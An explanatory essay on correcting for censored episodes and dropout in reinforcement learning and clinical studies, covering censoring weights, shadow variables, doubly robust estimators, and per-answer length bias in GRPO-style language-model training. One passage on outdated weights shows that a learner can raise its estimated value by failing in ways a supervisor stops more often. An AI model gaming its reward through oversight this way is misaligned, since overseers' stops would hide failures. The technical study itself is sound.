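The sepsis records show how easily missing data can be confused with a treatment's results. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe deaths as a source of missing data, because patients who died had shorter records and worse organ function. Their main analysis considered only early discharge, since very few patients died within the 48 hours they studied. Over a longer period, deaths would be among the most important results of a treatment, and the reward should include them.

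Being fired can also be a real outcome. Suppose a program advises new salespeople, and its reward is the wages they earn. If bad advice gets one of them fired, her lost wages are a consequence of that advice, and the right target for the last step is r. If her records stop because her employer changes its payroll software, she is still earning, and the program should estimate her unrecorded wages.

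Whether the supervisor's stop counts as an outcome depends on how the robot will be used. If she will be there after training, and a stopped episode is really worth 0, the robot's true value under her supervision is 4, so scoring the stops as 0 is correct. If each stop wastes time worth 2 units of reward, that value is (5,000 − 1,000 − 800)/1,000 = 3.2. If the robot will work alone, its value is 0.

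## How can a learner correct for the part of an episode it never saw?

When the supervisor stopped 400 of the 500 episodes in which the warning light came on, the finished episodes contained too few failures. Bootstrapping fixed that, but a learner that uses only complete returns can't bootstrap. It can instead make each remaining failure count for more. One in five episodes with the light on ran to the end, so each of those 100 episodes counts five times. The supervisor stopped none of the 500 episodes with the light off, so each of those counts once:

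(500 × 1 × 10 + 100 × 5 × (−10))/1,000 = 0

This is the correct value. The multipliers 1 and 5 are censoring weights. For an episode that escaped the cut-off, the weight is one divided by the probability that an episode with the same record escapes. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. Stopped episodes get a weight of zero, but engineers still have to count them to calculate the escape probability.

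### Why the weighted average is right

Let G be the return an episode earned or would have earned, and X its record before any cut-off. O is 1 if the episode escaped the cut-off and 0 if it didn't, and e(X) is the probability of escaping with that record. E stands for an average over all episodes. Then

E[O × G/e(X)] = E[ E[O × G | X]/e(X) ]

= E[ P(O = 1 | X) × E[G | X]/e(X) ]

= E[ E[G | X] ] = E[G]

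The first line groups the episodes by their records. The second splits an average of a product into a product of averages, which is valid if the cut-off is ignorable, meaning that escaping it is independent of the return among episodes with the same record. In the third line, P(O = 1 | X) and e(X) are equal, so they cancel.

The weights correct only for differences that appear in the record. If the learner can't see the warning light, all 1,000 episodes have the same record and the same escape probability of 0.6. Every finished episode then gets a weight of 1.67, and the weighted average is 6.67, the same as if the learner had discarded the stopped episodes.

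If an episode could have stopped at several points, its weight is the inverse of its chance of getting past all of them, which is the product of its chances of getting past each one. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* calculates weights this way over a patient's successive visits. If a patient's chances of staying at three visits were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, her chance of staying throughout was 0.36, so her weight is 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

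Researchers usually have to estimate these probabilities, but using estimates can give a better answer even when the true probabilities are known. Suppose the supervisor stops each light-on episode with probability 0.8, and by chance only 90 of the 500 escape. Using the known weight of 5 gives an estimate of (5,000 − 4,500)/1,000 = 0.5. Using the observed escape rate gives a weight of 500/90, or about 5.56, and the estimate is 0 again. Robins, Rotnitzky and Bonetti (2001), in *Discussion of the Frangakis and Rubin Article*, state the general result that, in large samples with ignorable cut-offs, replacing known probabilities with efficient estimates never makes the weighted estimate less precise and usually makes it more precise.

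They trace the underlying theory to a 1992 chapter by Robins and Rotnitzky in a book on AIDS epidemiology. That chapter adjusted for patients who drop out by using surrogate markers, which are measurements that indicate how a disease is progressing. The markers have the same role as the robot's warning light. *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000) used such weights to compare survival between treatment groups. Its weights draw on prognostic factors that change over time, so a patient's weight can reflect how she was doing shortly before similar patients dropped out.

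Some patients are noncompliant, meaning they depart from the treatment under study. Researchers can deliberately end a patient's record at that point and give extra weight to similar patients who kept to the treatment. *Nonparametric Efficient Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2026) multiplies this weight by another that corrects for patients who lose contact. The two weights may cover different periods. In *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026), the weight for noncompliance stops when the prescribed treatment ends, but the weight for lost contact continues until the researchers can tell whether the patient survived. If they judge a two-month treatment by survival at six months, a patient has to follow the treatment for two months but remain on record for six.

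### Choosing treatments from the last decision backward

Goldberg and Kosorok used these weights in Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each possible action. Their version starts with the last treatment decision and estimates how long patients with a given history survive after each option. It then does the same for the decision before that, assuming that doctors will choose the best option at the last one, and continues back to the first decision. The reward for each stage is its length, so the return is the patient's survival time.

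Cancer patients don't all go through the same number of treatment stages, however. One may die during her first treatment while another goes on to a third, so there is no common last decision to start from. Goldberg and Kosorok solve this by constructing an auxiliary problem in which every patient has the same number of stages. If a patient dies in the first of three stages, they add two empty stages with randomly drawn treatments. These stages have zero length, so they add nothing to the return. If a patient outlives the study's time limit, they count her survival only up to the limit and fill the remaining stages the same way. They prove that every treatment policy has the same value in both problems, so the best policy in the auxiliary problem is also best for the real patients.

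When a patient drops out, her current stage still has a real length, but nobody records it. The algorithm leaves that stage out and gives extra weight to finished stages. Each finished stage gets a weight of one divided by the probability of remaining in the study at least that long.

It may seem odd to need weights at all, since Goldberg and Kosorok assume that dropout is unrelated to the patient's health. But a patient who lives longer has more time in which to drop out. Suppose 50 patients live one year and 50 live three, and 80% of patients are still in the study after one year but only 40% after three. The researchers record 40 deaths at one year and 20 at three. The average of these survival times is 100/60, or 1.67 years, although the true average is 2. The weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.4 = 2.5, and they give

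(40 × 1.25 × 1 + 20 × 2.5 × 3)/100 = 2

Goldberg and Kosorok use the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate the chance of staying in the study. They reverse its usual roles, so dropping out is the event and death cuts the record short.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated three-year cancer trial. Each patient had a tumour size and a wellness score, where 1 was the best score and anything below 0.25 counted as failure. Patients needed treatment whenever the tumour reached a critical size. The aggressive treatment shrank the tumour more but lowered wellness by 0.5 points, while the milder one lowered it by 0.25. Wellness then slowly recovered as the tumour grew back. Each patient had one to three treatments.

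The learned policies kept patients alive longer than any of the eight fixed treatment sequences when up to 30% of records were censored. Average survival was a little over 17 months, compared with 17.85 months for the best possible policy. Goldberg and Kosorok attribute the gap to estimating values with straight lines when the true values follow a curve.

They also tried two shortcuts, leaving out the weights and deleting every censored patient. When dropout times were spread evenly, either shortcut made only a moderate difference. When half the records were censored and fewer long survival times remained, deleting the censored patients did substantial harm. So the benefit of the weights depends on the pattern of dropout as well as its amount.

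### Weights when the reason for leaving is hidden

Goldberg and Kosorok list dropout that depends on a patient's condition as an open problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues allow it to depend even on the reward that nobody got to record. They estimate the value of a policy from old records, using Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With complete records, the true values satisfy the Bellman equation, which says that for every state and action,

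average of r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) = 0

A learner can solve this equation using only the steps in the record. That works under ignorable dropout because, among steps with the same state and action, good and bad results are equally likely to go missing. Under informative dropout they are not, so Wang, Xu and colleagues weight each observed step:

average of observed/(1 − λ) × [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)] = 0

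Here "observed" is 1 if the reward and next state were recorded and 0 otherwise, and λ is the probability of dropping out at that step. They prove that the resulting value estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, provided the weights are right.

Each weight in this equation covers a single step, which helps in long episodes. If an episode has a 2% risk of being cut off at each of 100 steps, about 13% of episodes finish, so a complete return needs a weight of about 7.5, while a single step needs a weight of only 1.02.

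λ is hard to find because it depends on the reward and the next state, which are missing for the people who dropped out. Wang, Xu and colleagues use a shadow variable, a recorded variable that helps predict the outcome but affects dropout only through the outcome. Suppose 200 patients take a test before treatment. The reward is 10 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one.

| Earlier test | Patients | Good outcomes on record | Bad outcomes on record | Missing |
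|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Low | 100 | 10 | 80 | 10 |

Let x be the weight for a good outcome and y the weight for a bad one. If the test affects dropout only through the outcome, the same two weights apply in both rows, and the weighted patients in each row have to add up to 100:

40x + 20y = 100

10x + 80y = 100

The solution is x = 2 and y = 1, so half the patients with good outcomes left and none with bad outcomes did. This means 100 of the 200 patients had good outcomes, and the average reward was 5, compared with 3.33 for the observed rewards alone.

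If test scores were unrelated to the outcome, the ratio of good to bad recorded outcomes would be the same in both rows. The two equations would then be equivalent, and many pairs of weights would satisfy them. The other requirement, that the test has no separate effect on dropout, is harder to verify. If patients with low scores were also a fifth less likely to stay, whatever their outcome, the second row would show 8 good outcomes and 64 bad ones. Solving the equations would then give reasonable-looking weights of 1.83 and 1.33, but the resulting average reward of 4.4 would be wrong.

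Choosing a shadow variable therefore takes knowledge of the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a study of children's mental health in Connecticut in which some teachers did not return their assessments. Whether a teacher returned an assessment might depend on what she thought of the child, but probably not on a separate report by the parents. The parents' report also helps predict the teacher's assessment, so it can serve as a shadow variable. For sepsis patients who leave intensive care early, Wang, Xu and colleagues use the previous score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. They argue that once we know a patient's present health, her earlier score doesn't help predict whether she will leave.

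### What weighting corrected in tests

In the simulation where high rewards made people leave, an average case had roughly a 10% chance of dropping out at each step. With 1,000 records, Wang, Xu and colleagues' weights reduced the bias from −0.614 to −0.023, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 94% of experiments instead of 82%. Weighting increased the standard error only slightly, from 0.587 to 0.602, because most weights were close to 1. When dropout was ignorable, weighting made almost no difference.

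A test with real patients is harder because nobody knows what would have happened to those who left. Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore took 4,490 complete sepsis records and removed parts of them according to a rule they had invented, under which patients in better condition were more likely to leave. They evaluated a policy fitted to the doctors' actual choices and three policies learned by different algorithms:

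| Policy | Complete records | After dropout, unweighted | After dropout, weighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors' choices | 1.075 | 0.504 | 0.988 |
| DQN | 2.160 | 1.437 | 2.227 |
| Dueling DQN | 2.368 | 1.672 | 2.450 |
| BCQ | 2.085 | 1.403 | 2.147 |

All four weighted estimates are within 0.09 of the value from complete records, while the unweighted ones are too low by 0.57 to 0.72. These results come from a single data set, and the weighted estimates have standard errors of 0.5 to 0.8, so they could easily have been further off. The ranking of the four policies is the same in every column, so the missing data would not have led to choosing the wrong policy.

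The invented rule also made the test easier for the method, because it used the same kinds of measurements as the researchers' dropout model and guaranteed that the earlier coma score was a valid shadow variable. On the original sepsis data, where the score's validity was not guaranteed, weighting raised the four estimates by only 0.02 to 0.11. Estimates should rise if healthier patients leave early, but these increases are much smaller than the standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6.

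### Adding a prediction

A learner can combine weights with predictions. It first predicts the return of every episode, including the stopped ones, and then uses the finished episodes to correct the average prediction. Suppose it correctly predicts 10 for the robot's episodes with the light off, but predicts −8 instead of −10 for those with the light on. The average prediction is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1. The 100 failures that ran to the end each returned 2 less than predicted. Each has a weight of 5, so together they lower the average by 100 × 5 × 2/1,000 = 1, which gives a corrected estimate of 0.

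Suppose the prediction is right but the weight is wrong, say 2 instead of 5. The finished failures match their predictions, so there is nothing to correct and the estimate is still 0. If both the prediction and the weight are wrong in this example, the estimate is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because its estimate is right if either model is right. Robins and colleagues recommend it for incomplete survival records, though it still requires the cut-off to be ignorable.

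*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) introduces two estimators for cases with a single decision, such as which offer to send a customer. Both use censoring weights, and the second adds predictions. The second is doubly robust only in a limited sense. It remains correct if either its predictions or its model of how the old policy chose actions is right, but like the first, it needs a correct model of censoring.

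They also show what happens if an analyst treats the last recorded time as the time of the event. Suppose 80% of customers stay with a company for at least a year, but only 75% of records last that long. If the two durations are unrelated, only 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of customers will appear to have stayed a year.

Kubota and colleagues tested the estimators on records from a Starbucks loyalty programme, where the outcome was the time between an offer and the customer's first purchase. They built a simulator from the records so they would know the right answers, and added censoring that depended on customers' characteristics. The mean squared error was 216.7 for action weighting without a censoring correction, 11.8 with censoring weights, and 10.7 with both censoring weights and predictions. Censoring weights alone raised the variance from 3.1 to 10.5 but cut the squared bias from 213.7 to 1.4.

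Decisions improved much less. When the researchers used the estimators to choose offers under a budget, the average time to purchase fell by about 2%, from 39.11 for the uncorrected method with predictions to 38.16 for the corrected one. If censoring lowers the estimates for all actions by similar amounts, a learner with badly biased estimates can still choose a good action.

*Optimal Treatment Policy Estimation for Recurrent Events with a Competing Terminal Event* (2026) applies the weights to a more complicated medical outcome, events that can recur until something such as death prevents any more. It also uses an instrument, a variable that influences which treatment patients receive, to correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment. The instrument does not correct for unrecorded reasons for dropping out, so the censoring weights still rely on the record to account for why patients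 drop out.

We should not use censoring weights to correct for death. If two of ten patients die and we give the eight survivors extra weight to make up for them, we estimate outcomes as if nobody had died. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) therefore models death and dropout separately, and estimates outcomes for patients who would survive under any of the treatments.

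### When the weights fail

The weighted estimate becomes unstable when few episodes run to the end. Suppose the supervisor stops 99% of the 500 episodes with the light on, leaving five, each with a weight of 100. If mild faults return −2 and severe ones −12, changing the fault in one unstopped episode from mild to severe shifts the estimate by 100 × 10/1,000 = 1. With a weight of 5, the shift would be only 0.05.

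Kubota and colleagues' formula shows how quickly the variance grows as fewer records escape. If all customers are alike and the policy is unchanged, the variance from each record is S/e − S², where S is the chance of surviving to a given time and e is the escape probability. For S = 0.5, this is 0.25 when every record is complete, 4.75 when one in ten escapes and 49.75 when one in a hundred does. Matching the precision of complete records therefore takes 19 times as many records in the second case and 199 times as many in the third.

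Engineers can limit the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. Wang, Xu and colleagues treat any escape probability below 0.01 as 0.01, which limits the weights to 100. In the robot example with five escaped failures, each returning −10, a limit of 20 would give an estimate of (5,000 − 5 × 20 × 10)/1,000 = 4 instead of the true value of 0. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*, a systematic review, warns that extreme weights can bias results when groups differ greatly, and that weighting may fail if the dropout model is wrong or omits a common cause.

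Engineers can only partly check the dropout model against the records. They can test whether the weighted episodes have the warning light on half the time, as the full set does, but not whether the weights account for a rattle that nobody recorded. Without the light, weighting every finished episode by 1.67 gives a total of 1,000 episodes, and so does weighting successes by 1 and failures by 5. The first weighting gives an estimate of 6.67 and the second gives 0.

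The weights can also go out of date. Suppose a new policy fails as often as the old one, but its failures develop more slowly, so the supervisor stops only 250 of the 500. With the old weight of 5, the estimate is (5,000 − 250 × 5 × 10)/1,000 = −7.5. If she stops 450 instead, the estimate is (5,000 − 50 × 5 × 10)/1,000 = 2.5. Both policies have a true value of 0 without a supervisor. A learner that keeps the old weights therefore gets a higher estimate by failing in ways that the supervisor stops more often. Engineers can remove this incentive by re-estimating the escape probabilities whenever the policy changes.

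A learner that has only old records may be unable to correct for what it never saw. Gundem and Qi (2025), in *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy*, study shops whose records show sales but not demand. If a shop sells all ten of its watches, the owner knows only that at least ten customers wanted one. A luxury brand may do best by running out repeatedly, because this makes the watches seem exclusive and supports higher prices. But a shop that rarely ran out has no records of what happens after many sell-outs in a row.

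Gundem and Qi call the necessary overlap "censoring coverage". Their method fills in missing profits instead of using weights, but it has the same limitation. After a run of sell-outs as long as the longest in the records, it has to choose an action that avoids another sell-out, so it finds the best policy only if that action is also the most profitable.

Goldberg and Kosorok, Wang, Xu and colleagues, and Kubota and colleagues all work with fixed sets of records about patients, customers or simple simulated systems. None of them trains a large language model. A language model's policy changes throughout training, so engineers would have to keep re-estimating the escape probabilities.

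### Bounds, assumptions and follow-up

If engineers don't trust any dropout model, they can use the lowest and highest possible values, which are 0 and 8 for the robot. The width of this range is the share of episodes that are missing times the difference between the best and worst possible returns, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. The range requires no assumption about why the supervisor stopped an episode, but engineers can't use it to decide whether to prefer a safe alternative worth 3, because 3 lies inside it. If she had stopped only 50 episodes, the range would have been 1 wide. Engineers can calculate the range only if they know the limits on returns.

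A sensitivity analysis asks how strong the hidden dependence would have to be to change the conclusion. Let f be the fraction of the robot's 400 stopped episodes that would have failed. The value is then

(4,000 + 400 × (10 − 20f))/1,000 = 8 − 8f

This equals 3 when f is 0.625, so the risky task is better than the safe one if fewer than 62.5% of the stopped episodes would have failed. Only one in six of the finished episodes failed, so the engineers can ask the supervisor whether failures could have been almost four times as common among the episodes she stopped. That is clearly possible if she stopped episodes when she heard a rattle.

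Scharfstein and Robins (2002), in *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, first correct for recorded differences between patients and then vary the assumed strength of any remaining dependence. Wang, Xu and colleagues similarly advise researchers who are unsure of their shadow variable to check how their results change with a different one.

Letting a random sample of the stopped episodes continue replaces the assumption with evidence. If engineers draw 40 of the 400 by lot, each stands for ten, whatever the supervisor's reasons for stopping them. If all 40 return −10, the estimate is

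(4,000 − 40 × 10 × 10)/1,000 = 0

If 30 fail and 10 succeed, the estimate is 2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 3. The 40 extra episodes have narrowed the width of the range from 8 to about 2.

The engineers can give stopped episodes different chances of being continued, as long as they know each episode's chance. They could continue half of those that pose no danger and one in 50 of those that might damage the robot, then weight the continued episodes by 2 and 50, respectively. Robins and colleagues note that medical researchers may likewise choose to follow up more of the patients who left early.

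Follow-up works less well when researchers can't trace everyone they select. Frangakis and Rubin proposed treating untraced patients as if the study had ended before anything happened to them. Robins and colleagues warn that this can cause severe bias if there are many such patients, and instead treat the search as another point at which a record can end. If researchers select one dropout in ten and find three quarters of those they select, a dropout's record has a 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 chance of being completed, so each completed record gets a weight of 1/0.075, or about 13.3. This again assumes that patients who can't be found fare like those with similar records who can, but the assumption now covers far fewer people. In a simulator, engineers can avoid this assumption by running every selected episode to the end.

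## How does an episode's length change its weight in training?

Censoring weights make some episodes count more to compensate for those that someone stopped. An episode's length can also change how much it counts, even if every episode runs to its natural end. Longer episodes contain more steps, so the designer has to decide whether to weight episodes equally or steps equally.

Suppose half of a robot's episodes last 10 steps and earn 10 in total, while the other half last 90 steps and earn 45. Its average return is 27.5. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove that this average splits into two factors, even when the length depends on the policy:

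average return = average length × average reward per visited state

The average episode here is 50 steps long. The second factor counts each step equally, so a total reward of 55 over 100 steps gives 0.55 per step, and 50 × 0.55 = 27.5. Counting each episode equally would instead give an average reward per step of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and a product of 37.5. That is too high because the 10 steps of the short episode would together count as much as the 90 steps of the long one.

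Ribera Borrell and colleagues restate an older result that discounting rewards by γ gives the same average return as not discounting them but ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, such episodes last 100 steps on average, which is why a robot that earns 1 per step forever has a value of 100.

### One factor for every episode

Many algorithms improve a policy by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the average return fastest. This gradient also has two factors:

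gradient = average length × average of [Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

The second average is over visited states and the actions taken there. Q(s, a) is the value of an action, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses it, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the parameters that makes that action more likely.

Some textbook versions leave out the average episode length. At any given point in training, it is a single positive number that multiplies everything else, so leaving it out changes the size of the update but not its direction. If episodes last 50 steps on average, the update becomes one-fiftieth as large.

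Engineers could make up for a fixed factor by raising the learning rate, the setting that scales each update, but episode lengths change as the policy improves. Ribera Borrell and colleagues trained a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Its episodes shrank from about 10,000 steps to about 100. Without the length factor, the effective learning rate therefore grew roughly a hundredfold during training, so a rate low enough for the end of training was far too low at the start.

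Each formula had its own tuned learning rate. Training with the formulas that included the length gave significantly better results on the car task, was faster on a two-jointed robot arm, and converged about twice as fast on a problem from molecular dynamics. Episodes got shorter with practice in all three tasks. For a robot that learns to stay upright, episodes would get longer, so the error would go the other way and the updates would shrink as the robot improved. The experiments used plain gradient ascent. Many common optimizers rescale their updates, which could make the missing factor less important in practice.

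Dividing each episode's contribution to a training step by the episode's length reduces the weight of long episodes more than that of short ones, so it can change the step's direction as well as its size. A widely used method for training language models does this.

### Scoring answers against one another

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and each answer is an episode, which ends when the model finishes the answer or reaches the length limit.

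In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. A checking program typically gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The advantage of an answer is

A = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

The group mean serves as the baseline, so engineers don't need to train a separate value estimate, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. If two of four answers are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

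For a group of G answers, where answer i has Lᵢ tokens, GRPO maximizes

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ]

Here ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once ρ has moved more than ε from 1 in the intended direction. At the start of an update, ρ is 1, so clipping has no effect and each token's weight is Aᵢ/Lᵢ, leaving out the shared factor 1/G.

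Suppose the right answers in the group of four have 200 and 700 tokens, and the wrong ones have 100 and 1,000. The table shows the push on each token, in thousandths, under three ways of dividing:

| Answer | Tokens | Divide by own length | Divide by all 2,000 tokens in the group | Divide by a fixed 4,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 200 | +5.00 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Right | 700 | +1.43 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
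| Wrong | 100 | −10.00 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

With GRPO's division, the push against each token is ten times weaker in the long wrong answer than in the short one. Suppose the model chooses early on between a short line of reasoning and a long one, and both lead to a wrong answer. Training discourages both, but it discourages the short one ten times as strongly, so the long one becomes more likely relative to the short one. Among right answers, the division favours the short ones.

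The update works roughly as if each answer's score were its advantage divided by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 scores −0.01 at 100 tokens but −0.001 at 1,000, so the longer mistake scores better. The checking program gives both answers a reward of 0, so this bias toward long mistakes comes entirely from the update rule.

### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) while studying why models write longer answers as reinforcement learning proceeds. The best-known case was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples. Many researchers took its increasingly long answers as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the model it started from already did this, and that reflecting did not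 necessarily make R1-Zero's answers more accurate.

An alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or wrong. With 16 answers per question, the standard deviation is 0.5 if eight are right but only 0.24 if one is, so dividing by it roughly doubles the relative weight of the question with one right answer.

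They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with each method. Answers grew longer under both as the model improved. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after progress had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter. A Llama model also wrote longer answers under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO again reduced the growth.

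Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, so these comparisons can't show how much of the difference comes from the length division alone. However, wrong answers in particular got shorter, as the argument about the division predicts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. Programs pack pretraining text into blocks of a fixed length, so the divisor is constant, but in reinforcement learning it varies with the length of each answer.

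Another method, called DAPO, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in a group then has the same weight, but length still has a small effect because a longer answer raises the total. If the 100-token mistake in the table grew to 1,000 tokens, the total would rise from 2,000 to 2,900, and the push against each of its tokens would become 1.45 times weaker, compared with ten times weaker under GRPO's division. The weights also still differ between questions, since a token in a 20,000-token group has a tenth of the weight it would have in a 2,000-token group.

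Equal weight per token also gives long answers more total weight. In the table, GRPO divides by each answer's own length, so each answer gets a total push of +1 or −1. If we divide by all 2,000 tokens instead, the 1,000-token mistake gets a total push of −0.5 and the 100-token mistake gets −0.05.

### Right and wrong answers can move apart

If GRPO's division by length makes right answers shorter and wrong answers longer, the average length of all answers might hardly change. The best evidence therefore comes from researchers who track the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

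In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The wrong answers at first became shorter and then grew substantially, while the right answers stayed about the same length or grew slightly. The increase in average length therefore came mainly from the wrong answers, even though the model gave fewer of them as training went on.

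Part of this increase could come from a change in which questions the model still gets wrong. Suppose its wrong answers are 100 tokens long on easy questions and 500 on hard ones. If it gets equal numbers of each wrong, its wrong answers average 300 tokens. Once it has learned the easy questions, the average rises to 500, even though its answers haven't become longer on any question.

A comparison with a simpler method makes this explanation less likely to account for the whole effect. Samineni and colleagues also trained the model only to make its own right answers more likely. It improved at the puzzle, and its right and wrong answers stayed about equally long. When they also trained it to make its wrong answers less likely, the wrong answers grew longer again. But the model that learned only from right answers solved just 54% of the puzzles, compared with 71% under GRPO, so it probably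 still had more easy mistakes left.

These experiments suggest that training on wrong answers makes them longer, but they don't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Isolating that effect would require running GRPO with and without the division and changing nothing else.

The pressure to make wrong answers longer also depends on how many answers in the group are right. Samineni and colleagues note that it requires at least one right answer, because if every answer is wrong, they all have an advantage of zero. The pressure is strongest when wrong answers are rare. If six out of eight answers are right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73, compared with −1 when half are right.

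### How large is the effect?

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the bias is not very significant in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The arithmetic supports the claim of balance, since the advantages in a group always add up to zero and GRPO's division by length gives each answer a total weight equal to its advantage. The pull toward short right answers and the pull toward long wrong ones therefore start out about equally strong. But this balance concerns the average length. Right answers could still get shorter while wrong ones get longer, which would waste computation on long mistakes.

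Liu, Yin and colleagues find a much larger effect in GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a related method that treats the answer as a unit. It replaces the separate ratios ρ with a single ratio for the whole answer:

s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_L)^(1/L)

The exponent 1/L again makes the push on each token inversely proportional to the answer's length. Clipping now removes whole answers from the update instead of single tokens. Training lowers the probability of wrong answers, so they tend to hit the lower limit on s, while right answers tend to hit the upper one. Engineers often set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one. Liu, Yin and colleagues, for example, set them at 0.0025 above 1 and 0.002 below it. Clipping then removes more wrong answers than right ones, so right answers dominate the update and training favours brevity.

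Under GSPO, a model that works with both images and text wrote shorter and shorter answers as training went on. Under GRPO, with the same settings, its answers grew longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues' method, LUSPO, cancels the division by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length. They compared it with GSPO on two text models. The average covers four sets of mathematics problems for the smaller model and two for the larger:

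| Model | Tokens per answer, GSPO | Tokens per answer, LUSPO | Average score, GSPO | Average score, LUSPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0 | 80.0 |

These lengths combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the right answers had become too short. Length also depends on the questions. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the image-and-text model's training, its answers grew longer even under GSPO. Their experiments also don't include GRPO without its division, so the claim that the bias is small there rests on the argument about balance.

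Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only its wrong answers or only its right ones, after calculating the advantages from the full group as usual. The bias should be easiest to see when the model learns only from wrong answers, because nothing then counteracts the pull toward longer mistakes. Yet removing the bias changed the scores on two sets of competition problems by less than two points. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, the score of the model trained on wrong answers fell from 34.95 to 33.18.

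They compared scores, not lengths, but one of their tests gives indirect evidence about length. When they limited answers to 8,192 tokens, this model's score on AIME 2024 fell by 5.26 points with the bias and by 4.90 points without it. If removing the bias had made its answers much shorter, we would expect a much smaller drop without it.

These results may differ because the models differ. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared GRPO's division with DAPO's on two models. Methods that divide by each answer's length trained unstably on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not yet been trained to reason at length, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones. Training was stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from the long solutions of a stronger model.

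Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much answers to the same question vary in length. In the first ten training steps, the standard deviation of these lengths was 1.10 times their mean for the first model and 0.45 times for the second. Dividing by length makes the weights of two answers differ by a factor of only 1.2 if they have 900 and 1,100 tokens, but by a factor of 10 if they have 100 and 1,000.

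This would also explain why Mu and colleagues saw so little change, since they tested the same distilled model. Both Liu, Chen and colleagues and Samineni and colleagues found longer mistakes in base models. The explanation comes from comparing two models, but engineers can easily check it by measuring how much episode lengths vary within each group before training.

Shorter answers are not always better. Liu, Yin and colleagues see growing length as a sign of growing ability, while Liu, Chen and colleagues see much of it as waste. Nohara and colleagues trained several models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% without a penalty, when its answers averaged over 12,000 tokens, and 24.7% with a penalty that shortened them to about 6,600. Removing the length bias doesn't guarantee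 the best length, but it makes the remaining growth or shrinkage easier to interpret.

### Short answers arrive first

Length can also determine whether an answer enters a training update at all. Training programs generate many answers in parallel, and a few may take far longer than the rest. Waiting for the slowest leaves much of the hardware idle, so many systems work asynchronously, updating the model as soon as enough answers have finished.

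Suppose a program generates 100 answers at a time. Half the answers it starts take one minute and the other half take ten, and whenever one finishes, the program starts another. About 100 answers finish in the first nine minutes, all of them short, while long answers gradually fill nearly all 100 places. From minute 10 to minute 19, about 100 short answers and 100 long ones finish.

The early surplus of short answers fades because no more than 100 answers can be unfinished at once. After the program has started 1,000 answers, at least 44% of the finished ones are long. After 10,000, at least 49% are. The surplus fades only if the program lets every answer finish and draws new questions in the intended proportions.

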